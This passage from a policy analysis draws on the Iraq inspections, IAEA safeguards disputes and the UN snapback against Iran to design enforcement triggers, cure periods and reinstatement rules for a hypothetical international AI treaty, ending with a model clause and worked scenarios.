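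The Council had therefore decided in advance what a procedural breach would mean in law, but not what would happen as a result. Inspectors were to report any breach, and the Council would then meet to consider the situation. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" for the use of force, and Britain, France, Russia and China said much the same. But Negroponte added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions.

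Even the 30-day deadline was less strict than it looked. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that taking longer over the civilian programmes would not count as a violation.

Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December, on time. Hans Blix, who now led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said the declaration lacked the evidence to settle questions left open in 1998. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA said Iraq was cooperating well on access but needed to find evidence "to exonerate themselves", according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*.

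On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Council that "it is not enough to open doors". He said that reports from earlier inspections did not claim that banned weapons remained in Iraq, but did not exclude it either. UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) quotes him as saying that the reports pointed to missing evidence and inconsistencies. He took some care to present this as an inability to verify whether Iraq still had banned weapons.

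Britain and the United States had already answered the question that Blix left open. *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a chapter of Britain's official inquiry into the war, quotes a statement of their position that Saddam Hussein had the weapons and that the inspectors' purpose was to report whether he was fully cooperating. On that view, a failure to cooperate did not need to prove anything about weapons. A draft second resolution, printed by CBS News, again cited the clause on false statements, but it never came to a vote. The United States and Britain invaded in March.

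Investigators who searched Iraq after the war found no weapons stockpiles. Before the war, UN inspectors had been dealing with only one substantive breach, a small one involving missiles that flew about 30 km too far.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025) uses captured Iraqi records to explain why Iraq could not clear itself. In 1991 Saddam ordered officials to destroy the banned weapons in secret. They also destroyed most of the records that could have proved the destruction, to hide how large the programmes had been. At one centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built a replica free of uranium traces. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, told the scientist preparing a disclosure to include only activities the inspectors already knew about.

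When Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq released far more, including boxes of documents that officials had planted in a henhouse on his farm for inspectors to find. Western analysts took this as proof of how well Iraq could hide things. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how this left Iraq with no good option, since new admissions made an end to sanctions less likely and continued denial also kept them in place.

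By 2002, then, anyone should have expected an incomplete declaration from Iraq, whether it still had weapons or had destroyed them along with the paperwork. In the terms of the 50-party example, the declaration should have barely changed the odds that Iraq had weapons. Inspectors were getting into sites and finding little, which was better evidence and suggested that Iraq no longer had them.

Iraq's past deceit affected how analysts interpreted even its honest conduct. Dupuis, in *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, describes an intercepted order to remove references to nerve agents. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the order in February 2003 as proof of concealment, but a Pentagon study later concluded that the Iraqis had been clearing away traces of old weapons. According to Time's summary of the CIA's own review, the agency's analysts believed Saddam was still lying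 about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

Historians disagree about why Saddam didn't do more to dispel the suspicion. The Pentagon study found that he wanted some audiences to think the weapons were gone and others, including Israel, to think he might still have them, which fits Baliga and Sjöström's model. Pauly found no new evidence for a bluff aimed at Iran or Israel and thinks Iraqi officials mainly feared punishment for whatever they admitted. The difference matters to a drafter because a promise of leniency might persuade a government that fears punishment to tell the truth, but would do little for one that is bluffing its neighbours.

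Iraq is an imperfect test of procedural triggers. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) explains that scholars still disagree over whether the main reason for the war was fear of Iraqi weapons or a wish to extend American power. Pauly cites remarks suggesting that President George W. Bush had made up his mind by the spring of 2002, months before Resolution 1441. The final American ultimatum demanded that Saddam leave the country, which no declaration could have satisfied. Saddam was not entirely innocent either, since the Pentagon study concluded that he meant to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended. But the Council's clause let governments that wanted war cite a breach without showing that the weapons existed.

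### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s, inspectors made the opposite mistake about Iraq. It had joined the NPT and put its research reactors under IAEA safeguards, and it passed inspections at its declared sites. After Israel bombed one of the reactors in June 1981, Saddam devoted more resources to a secret programme. Iraqi scientists avoided foreign suppliers who might reveal the programme and tried several methods of enriching uranium. In January 1986 they separated uranium isotopes with electromagnets.

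By 1987 a group was working on a bomb at Tuwaitha, the research centre that also housed the safeguarded reactors. Israeli intelligence first heard of secret enrichment in 1989, and American officials learned the full extent of the programme only after the Gulf War. ElBaradei later compared the agency in those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Two historians Pauly cites think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

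Iraq was in serious procedural breach throughout, because it had not declared the enrichment work. But nobody could act on the missing declaration without knowing it was missing. A trigger based on late reports or refused visits would not have gone off.

Good conduct is often only weak evidence of innocence. In the 50-party example, each party starts with a 4% chance of being a cheat. Admitting inspectors all year lowers that to 1.7%, while filing on time lowers it only to 3.4%. A secretariat that moved its inspectors away from every party that filed on time would help the most careful cheats.

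### Acting on an inability to verify

If the secretariat in the example accused every party that refused an inspection of cheating, it would be wrong almost half the time. Drafters might therefore prefer a finding that it was unable to verify the site for 30 days, which would be true in every case. That finding can justify precautions because the other parties have lost an assurance they were owed.

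The standard nuclear safeguards agreement already lets the IAEA's Board act on such a finding. It also defines the aim of safeguards as detecting diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to find a weapon.

Carlson uses this wording to support his presumption against states that hide material. On his reading, the agency has to show that a state failed to declare material or an activity, or removed material from safeguards, that the failure is significant, and that the purpose is not clearly peaceful. The state then has to explain itself, which it can try to do by cooperating fully and answering questions. The argument is reasonable because the state knows what it did and the inspectors may not. Without such a rule, a government could benefit from destroying the evidence.

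Carlson's 2022 paper adds some protections. The Board must investigate any reasonable explanation before concluding that there was diversion, and it can't reach that conclusion just because it doesn't know the purpose. A state with a serious safety problem may temporarily limit access if it promptly works out another way to do the checks with the agency. No state had invoked that provision by 2022.

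But the burden can be impossible to meet. ElBaradei asked Iraq for exonerating evidence, which Iraq had destroyed eleven years earlier. Iraq was to blame for that, but its failure to produce the evidence could no longer show whether it had weapons. In his January statement, published by the United Nations, Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors as a way to build confidence. South Africa shows that a state can clear its name, at least when it has chosen to disarm and wants outsiders to believe it.

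An AI treaty should therefore shift the burden of proof only for questions that an honest party can answer. Such a party can account for 1,000 chips missing from a hall by producing the chips or the records of their sale, but it cannot prove that it has no secret cluster. Whether it can answer questions about past computation depends on whether the logs survive. After a 30-day refusal, it can still hand over intact logs, but it cannot recover logs destroyed in an air strike. If the logs are lost, the secretariat should record the gap permanently and go back to judging the party on what can still be checked.

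The other weakness is political. Blix was careful not to say that Iraq had weapons, and it made little difference. Governments that already believed in the weapons treated each unanswered question as further support. Carlson's approach doesn't fully separate the two ideas either, since on his reading an inability to verify can itself lead to a finding of non-compliance. A treaty could keep them apart by fixing the wording of the record in advance:

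> The secretariat could not verify [site] from [date] to [date]. This record does not establish that the party exceeded a training limit.

Hostile governments could still ignore the second sentence, but it would prevent them from claiming the secretariat's authority for an accusation the secretariat had not made. An honest party will also object that a suspended shipment does it the same harm however the suspension is recorded. That is true, and the only real answer is to keep that harm small enough for an innocent party to bear.

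### Does breaking a safeguards agreement break the NPT?

Lawyers have a similar argument about whether one breach also counts as another. Article II of the NPT bans making nuclear weapons and Article III covers safeguards, but the detailed duties are in each state's safeguards agreement, so it is not obvious that a state that breaks its agreement has also broken the treaty.

Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, wanted the NPT's members to agree that it has. He proposed that they treat any future non-compliance with safeguards as a violation of Article III, and assume that the most serious deliberate cases also violate Article II. At an event that month, summarised in Acton and Perkovich's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009), he named three such cases:

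- diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material to an undeclared or unsafeguarded facility
- ending safeguards unilaterally
- failing to declare the construction of an enrichment or reprocessing plant as the safeguards agreement requires

Acton argued that it was "virtually impossible" to build a nuclear weapon without doing at least one of these. The next day, President Obama revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant near Qom, and Acton took this as evidence that the third was important.

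Carnegie Endowment's *Safeguards non-compliance is an NPT violation* (2009) said people often dismissed safeguards non-compliance as minor reporting failures. Acton made his proposal because he thought the Security Council would find it harder to do nothing about a violation of the NPT. A general rule would also make it harder to excuse allies. He acknowledged that there was no consensus on the law, and that his rule would not oblige the Council to take any particular action.

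If a state can't build a bomb without committing one of the three breaches, then a state that has committed none is probably not building one. Whether a state that has committed a breach is probably building a bomb depends on how often states commit these breaches for other reasons, which is the same question as how often honest parties refuse inspectors. States presumably almost never divert a significant quantity of nuclear material for any other reason, so it is safe to assume that a state that does so is building a bomb. That assumption is less safe for an undeclared plant when the state disputes the date by which it had to declare it, as Iran did over Natanz.

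Daniel Joyner, a law professor, took the opposite view in a 2011 book, excerpted in Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?*. He reads Article III of the NPT as a duty to conclude a safeguards agreement of a certain type. General international law already requires states to keep their agreements, so he thinks a further duty in Article III to comply with the safeguards agreement would be redundant.

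Joyner also questions the IAEA's authority to decide the matter. The agency is one of the two parties to each safeguards agreement, and he finds no precedent in international law for letting one party give a binding judgement against the other. Under the IAEA's Statute, legal disputes go to the International Court of Justice. Joyner therefore considers a finding of non-compliance preliminary and technical, and it may concern no more than an accounting error. In his view, only a court could find that the state had committed a *material breach*, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose.

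His caution about technical findings is sound, but the argument from redundancy is weak. A state owes compliance with its safeguards agreement to the IAEA. If Article III also requires compliance, the state owes it to every other NPT member too, which gives those members their own legal grounds for complaint. The article's wording also supports this reading, since each state "undertakes to accept safeguards" and must have them applied to all its material. Carlson reads the article as Acton would like others to, holding that non-compliance violates Article III and that whether it also violates Article II depends on the circumstances.

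Joyner's approach would also leave most breaches with no court to rule on them. As he acknowledges, the NPT doesn't give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, so a case could reach it only by some other route. Acton's approach would give IAEA officials even more reason to avoid the word "non-compliance", because it would automatically mean a violation of the NPT.

The drafters of an AI treaty can avoid most of this dispute by putting the duties to declare, admit inspectors and protect seals in the treaty itself, and stating that each party owes them to all the others. Breaking one would then plainly be a breach of the treaty. The training limit should have its own article and standard of proof, so that a finding that a party broke one of these duties doesn't count as a finding that it broke the limit. If the parties want an exception for extreme cases, as Acton did,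 they should list the acts that create a presumption that the limit was broken, and allow the accused party to rebut it. Moving 10,000 registered chips to an undeclared site might belong on the list, but submitting a register late would not.

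## Setting the consequence, the time to correct and the way back

Proposals for automatic consequences range from extra inspections to air strikes. Harsher consequences deter more cheats but do more damage when they are applied to an honest party. In the 50-party example, 44% of the parties that kept inspectors out for 30 days were honest.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, wanted the UN Security Council to decide in advance how to treat a state that broke its safeguards agreement. Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, called for a binding resolution that named no country and authorised three steps after any non-compliance finding. In July 2008, in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center and the Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt published a full draft:

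1. At the IAEA's request, the Council requires the state to give inspectors wider access.
2. The IAEA's Director General reports within 60 days. If the state is not cooperating fully, the Council orders it to suspend uranium enrichment, plutonium separation and related work, including research.
3. The Director General reports again within another 60 days. If the state still has not complied, the Council orders all other states to stop supplying it with military equipment.

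Goldschmidt chose an arms cut-off because it would not hurt the state's population. After that, the Council would decide in the usual way what to do. The whole sequence could take about four months, long enough for 1,000 AI chips to finish ten forbidden training runs.

A protocol attached to the draft sets out the wider access. The state would have 24 hours to answer questions and give inspectors access to people, documents and sites. Inspectors could record interviews and use their own transport, and the state would have to give reasons for rejecting an inspector. Many of these terms respond to Iran's conduct. In March 2003 Iran kept inspectors out of a building at the Kalaye workshop, saying no keys were available. It gave them full access in May but did not let them take samples until August, after it had considerably altered the premises.

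Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, made the plan's initial demands tougher but loosened its final step. The state would have to suspend its nuclear fuel work at once and sign a separate safeguards agreement for each facility. These agreements would stay in force even if the state left the NPT. If the 60-day report was unsatisfactory, the Council would meet to impose sanctions, but the plan would not set them in advance.

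Neither version is fully automatic, because the Council would still have to adopt a new resolution for each state. The 2008 draft says the Council "shall forthwith adopt" one, but a permanent member could still veto it. The 2018 version openly leaves the veto in place. The standing resolution is therefore mainly a promise about future votes, though it could speed up a decision by making a veto more embarrassing.

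Goldschmidt thinks such a resolution would probably have led the governors to report Iran to the Council in November 2003, because Iran could no longer have offered cooperation in exchange for delay. He may be right, but a compulsory halt to enrichment would also have given the governors another reason to avoid the word "non-compliance".

The order of the steps is also a problem because the state has to carry out the first two itself, by opening its sites and stopping its centrifuges. The arms cut-off is the only step other governments can impose without its help.

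### Ramberg's ladder

Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, proposed a much harsher scheme, quoted in Ford (2009), *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"*. It would begin once the IAEA had found a material breach of safeguards and the state had failed to correct it within a set time.

| Week | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Council demands that the state verifiably reverse the breach within two weeks |
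| 3 | All international commerce with the state stops |
| 5 | Commercial flights stop |
| 7 | A naval and air blockade begins |
| 9 | Military action |

If the ladder had started on the day the Board made its 2005 finding against Iran, the ninth week would have begun on 19 November, while the Board was still deciding whether to report it to the Security Council. The ladder also leaves little time to discover a mistake. The IAEA needed about three years to conclude that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Few governors would vote for a finding that could lead to war in nine weeks, so a threat this severe might never be used.

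### Snapback

Governments have used one form of automatic consequence against Iran. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal in Resolution 2231, it lifted its earlier sanctions but kept a way to restore them, known as *snapback*. Any participant in the deal could trigger this by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted (UN News, 2025).

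A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here it could only veto a resolution that would have stopped them. The designers intended this reversal, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes most of the steps:

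| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The three governments notify the Council |
| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted |
| 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Chinese and Russian draft to extend the deal for six months fails by the same vote |
| 28 September | The sanctions return |

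Both drafts fell short of the nine votes they needed, so they would have failed even without a veto. Six earlier resolutions came back into force, and Iran again had a legal duty to suspend all enrichment, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025).

The European complaint cited both substantive and procedural breaches. Iran had over 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, and it had cut back the IAEA's monitoring. The three governments offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

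During the 30 days, Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo on new inspection procedures. But the agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have verified before the period ended that Iran was carrying it out. It did not satisfy the Europeans. A treaty with a cure period therefore needs to define what counts as a cure, such as inspectors entering a named site, so that a party that has broken a promise can't meet the requirement just by making another.

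Russia and China said the notification was void. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran. They also said the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. According to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, that procedure allowed 35 days to resolve a disagreement before anyone could start snapback. If the notification was void, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and the old sanctions ended with it. At a later Council meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, China called on governments to carry out the resolution's termination measures. Britain replied that the three European governments had followed the resolution fully.

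The argument about lost rights has some force, since a government that has broken its side of a bargain has a weaker claim to enforce the rest. An AI treaty should state whether a party in breach can start the process, and name someone who must rule on that before the deadline.

The dispute also weakened the restored sanctions. The Council normally has a committee to oversee sanctions, but the one for Iran had lapsed, and Russia and China opposed an effort to revive it in September 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) described the committee as paralysed a year after the sanctions returned. The two major powers couldn't stop the sanctions from becoming law again, but they could still obstruct enforcement. A ban on chip shipments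 would be similarly weak if a large exporter refused to recognise it.

### What the MIRI draft does about violations

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring the party to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "Protective Actions". Either of its two initial members, the United States and China, can block any of these. The earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a 15-member council that decided most questions by majority, so no single country could block a penalty. Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council is quicker and better reflects the distribution of power in AI.

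One article comes close to a procedural trigger. If the secretariat judges that it can't be sure enough what some AI hardware is doing, the hardware must be switched off, and inspectors or approved equipment must confirm that it stays off. Nobody has to prove that a forbidden training run took place. Switching the hardware off suits cases where its use can't be verified, because chips without power can't train anything. But either country can veto the secretariat's decision, so the rule would work best against countries other than those two.

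Protective Actions are far more severe and need no vote beforehand. Any party may act if there is "credible evidence" that a state is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the articles on training, chips, monitoring or research. The acting party may hack a project, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other parties agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

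Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments would use force whatever the treaty said, and that written conditions would strengthen deterrence and help prevent abuse. This is reasonable, but the attacking government would still be the first to judge the evidence. Leaving a cluster off the register violates one of the listed articles, but that alone doesn't justify force, because the evidence has to point to an attempt to build superintelligence. Still, after Iraq it is easy to imagine a government using an incomplete register as part of its case. The draft should state that a late or incomplete register, a refused inspection or a broken seal is not credible evidence by itself.

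### Ford's objections

Christopher Ford, who had represented the United States at IAEA Board meetings on Iran, liked the idea of automatic consequences but worried about them "a lot", in part over who would control them.

| Design | Who can start it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt's resolution | The IAEA's Board, through a finding | Any permanent member, by breaking the promise to vote for the next step |
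| Ramberg's ladder | The IAEA, through a finding | The Security Council, if no permanent member objects |
| Snapback | Any participant in the Iran deal | The Security Council, with nine votes and no veto |
| Penalties in the draft by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Either of them |
| Protective Actions in the same draft | Any party | Nobody beforehand |

Ford argued that an automatic rule only moves the political decision to whoever makes the finding. Under Goldschmidt's and Ramberg's plans, that would be the IAEA's Board. Ford thought the fight over Iran had already turned the agency from a technical body into a political one, and that the power to trigger sanctions would make this worse. Ford took part in that fight and describes the other side with contempt. Still, the Board's long delay over Iran supports the objection. Snapback supports it too, because the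 Europeans made the decisive political choice when they decided to send a letter.

Ford also doubted that the permanent members would ever give up their vetoes. That was too pessimistic, since Russia and China accepted snapback six years later. But they accepted it only for one country and about ten years, as part of a deal they wanted, and then refused to recognise the result. They would probably be much less willing to accept a permanent rule that could apply to any of their partners.

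Ford's best objection is that if a state can correct a violation just by opening the site that was exposed, it gains from any hidden work inspectors miss and loses nothing when they find the rest. When somebody exposed a secret Iranian site, Iran usually let inspectors in eventually, sometimes after cleaning or demolishing it. Ford compares accepting this as a correction to letting burglars who are caught pay for the stolen goods found on them. Under Ramberg's ladder, Iran might have halted the escalation in the second week by opening one workshop, whatever it was planning elsewhere.

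### Why extra inspections suit a procedural breach

Despite these objections, Ford supported the more modest parts of Goldschmidt's plan, especially wider powers for inspectors. A procedural breach deprives the other parties of information, and extra inspections can recover some of it. An innocent party loses some time and privacy but may clear its name sooner. Inspectors can also look beyond the site that prompted the complaint, which partly answers the objection about shallow cures.

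Extra inspections work well as a consequence for a late register or a broken seal. They fail against a party that won't admit inspectors, because it can refuse the extra visits too. A treaty therefore also needs a consequence that other governments can impose without that party's cooperation. The obvious candidate is withholding chip shipments, much as parties that broke the Kyoto Protocol's rules could lose access to emissions trading.

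### Side effects

Penalties for lateness will produce punctual but useless filings. An official could send last quarter's register again with a new date. Random audits would catch some of this. If inspectors check a tenth of a party's registered sites each quarter, chosen at random from the full list each time, they have about a 57% chance of visiting a particular site within two years. Checking a fifth raises that to 83%. Audits at either rate would miss a site that the party never registered.

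Anyone who can grant extensions can use that power to help friends or extract favours. The treaty should therefore list the acceptable reasons for an extension, allow only one per deadline and require each decision to be published. An exporter friendly to the suspended country could also ignore the suspension and keep shipping chips, so the treaty should treat those shipments as a breach by the exporter. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of chip transfers, which would give the secretariat some chance to spot them.

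A penalised party may also retaliate. On the day of the Board's finding in June 2025, Iran announced a new enrichment site and said it would install more advanced centrifuges at its underground plant at Fordow (Liechtenstein and Gambrell, 2025, *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*). Iran had earlier retaliated by withdrawing cooperation that it considered voluntary, for example by removing cameras. An AI treaty could make all of its important monitoring compulsory, so that withdrawing it would be a further breach. But a party that has already lost every benefit has no reason to avoid another breach, so the automatic penalty should remove only some of the benefits.

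The most extreme way for a state to retaliate is to withdraw from the treaty. Goldschmidt wanted the permanent members of the UN Security Council to declare that none of them would cast a lone veto against sanctions on a state that left the NPT, though this would not bind them. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. A state that was leaving to train models would be unlikely to do either voluntarily. A more realistic rule would keep any existing suspension in force throughout the notice period, so that a state got no immediate relief by announcing its withdrawal. Some countries could still lose little by leaving, which is another reason to keep the automatic part of the consequence small.

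### A model clause

The following clause is for an imaginary treaty with quarterly registers. Day 0 is the due date.

> 1. If a party has not filed its register, the secretariat publishes a notice on day 1 and offers help. The party may file without further consequence until day 30.
> 2. From day 31, the secretariat may carry out up to three extra inspections a month at the party's registered sites.
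> 3. From day 60, other parties may not ship AI chips to the party until the secretariat certifies that it is back in good standing.
> 4. If a party refuses an inspection or removes registered equipment, day 0 is the day of the breach. The party has until day 10 to correct it. Extra inspections begin on day 11 and the suspension of chip shipments on day 20. The same shorter periods apply to a late register from a party that has more than 10,000 registered H100-equivalents.
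> 5. The parties may lift a suspension early, or impose any more serious measure, by two-thirds of the votes cast. The party concerned may not vote.
> 6. No action under paragraphs 1 to 4 establishes that a party exceeded a training limit.

The periods are shorter where delay is more dangerous. Even 20 days is long enough for a forbidden run on 1,000 chips, so the clause can't prevent one. The clause does limit how long the other parties go without information, and cameras and seals keep working in the meantime.

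Paragraph 5 uses votes cast so that abstentions don't count. All five of the IAEA's non-compliance findings with a recorded vote would have passed under this rule, including the one on Syria, where the vote was 17 to 6.

Some honest parties would still lose shipments. In the 50-party example, about 15 parties file late in a year. At CITES, 9 of the 31 parties the committee named missed their 60-day deadline. If the same share missed the deadline here, four or five parties a year would face suspension, nearly all of them honest. That estimate is probably too high, because the CITES parties had already missed three years of reports, but a drafter should expect a few suspensions of honest parties and choose a penalty they can withstand.

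### A poor state that files late

Suppose a poor state has 40 H100s at one university. Its register is due on 1 March, but the only official who knew how to complete it left in January. The secretariat publishes a notice on 2 March and gets no reply to its emails. It telephones the foreign ministry, finds a new contact and takes her through the form. She files on 24 March, day 23, and the secretariat takes no further action.

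If she had filed on 12 April, day 42, inspectors could have visited the university in the meantime and counted five servers in a morning. If the state had filed nothing by 30 April, day 60, it would have lost its chip imports. That might make little difference to a country that rarely buys chips, and help in the first month is likely to achieve more than suspending imports.

A government could also easily abuse the cure period by filing on day 29 every quarter, which would keep the other parties a month behind. After a party's second late register in 12 months, its cure period should fall to 10 days, unless the secretariat is still helping it set up an office.

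### A major power that refuses entry

Suppose a major power receives notice on 1 June of an inspection at a registered hall with 20,000 chips. It denies access, saying that the hall is also used for military work and that a rival could use the inspectors' findings to plan an attack. Under the 72-hour rule, this counts as a refusal on 4 June. The government has until 14 June to correct it, for instance by accepting managed access with the findings kept inside the secretariat. It doesn't, so extra inspections of its other sites can begin on 15 June, and other parties stop shipping it chips on 24 June.

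This country makes its own chips, so the suspension does it little harm. The secretariat could also decline to approve new training runs in the hall, as the MIRI draft allows when a party withholds data about a planned run. The government could start a run anyway, but it would be breaking the training rules themselves, and the other parties could vote on that. They might well get the required two-thirds and still be unable to make a major power obey.

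A more promising solution would be to switch the hall off. Inspectors could stay outside, meter the power supply and watch the exits to make sure nobody moved the chips. The government would keep its secrets, and the other parties would know that no training was happening there. The government's response to the offer would also be some evidence of whether it was cheating, because a cheat would have to interrupt its training run to accept. A refusal would not prove cheating, however, since the military may really need the hall.

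The result should be different if the danger is real. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring would reverse cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The model clause doesn't require anyone to decide who is to blame. If the treaty's safety assessor confirms the danger, the clock stops, and after 30 days other parties withhold only the chips meant for that hall.

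### A cheat that files on time

A third party has 30,000 registered chips, files every register early and welcomes inspectors. It also keeps 1,000 chips in an old warehouse, where it begins a forbidden run on 3 March and finishes it around 15 March. It leaves these chips out of its 1 June register. Because no register is late and no inspector is turned away, the clause never applies.

Suppose that in September the secretariat notices 1,000 unregistered chips in a seller's records and asks about them. Two days later the government registers the warehouse and calls the omission a clerical error. This is the shallow cure that Ford described, and it should have no effect, because the waiver for corrected mistakes ended when the secretariat asked about the chips. The secretariat would investigate the warehouse, and any penalty for the training run would need separate proof and a vote.

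### Returning to good standing

What a party must do to return should depend on what it did.

| Party | What it must do | Who certifies it | What stays on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor state | File a complete register | Secretariat staff, with a receipt | The date it filed |
| Major power | Open the hall, pass a chip count and hand over the surviving logs | Inspectors from countries that neither side has rejected | Any period without reliable logs |
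| Cheat | Put the hidden chips under seal, hand over its records and accept two years of extra inspections | The secretariat certifies the facts, and the parties vote on lifting the penalty | The violation, and the possibility that copies of the model survive |

The last entry poses a problem because a government can secretly copy a model's weights and then delete the original in front of witnesses. An inspector can certify where the chips are, but not that every copy of the model is gone. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem because they can weigh uranium and seal it.

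Goldschmidt's 2008 paper contains two tests for ending the extra inspections. In the explanation, they stop when the Board confirms that the original issues, and any that came up later, have been resolved. The draft resolution is stricter and requires the IAEA to conclude that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The looser test could end the inspections after a superficial correction, while the stricter one could keep an innocent state under special measures for years, because it is hard to prove that nothing is hidden.

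An AI treaty could use the looser test for automatic measures and the stricter one for penalties that follow a vote. A party that missed a filing deadline would only have to file, while a party that refused an inspection would also have to pass a count. A party that had hidden chips would face a wider search, because inspectors could no longer rely on its register to tell them where to look.

Certification also needs a deadline, or a slow secretariat could turn a short suspension into a long one. The secretariat might have 14 days to certify the correction after the party reports it. If the secretariat gives no written reason for refusing by then, the suspension should lapse. Penalties imposed by vote could expire after two years unless the parties renewed them. Iran's restored sanctions have no expiry date, and lifting them would take a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent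 member could veto.

Benefits can also return in stages. In November 2026 the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Under the model clause, a party that had refused an inspection could receive half of its delayed chips once it admitted inspectors and the rest once the count matched the register. Its government would then have an early benefit to point to, and the other parties would keep some leverage until the inspectors had finished.
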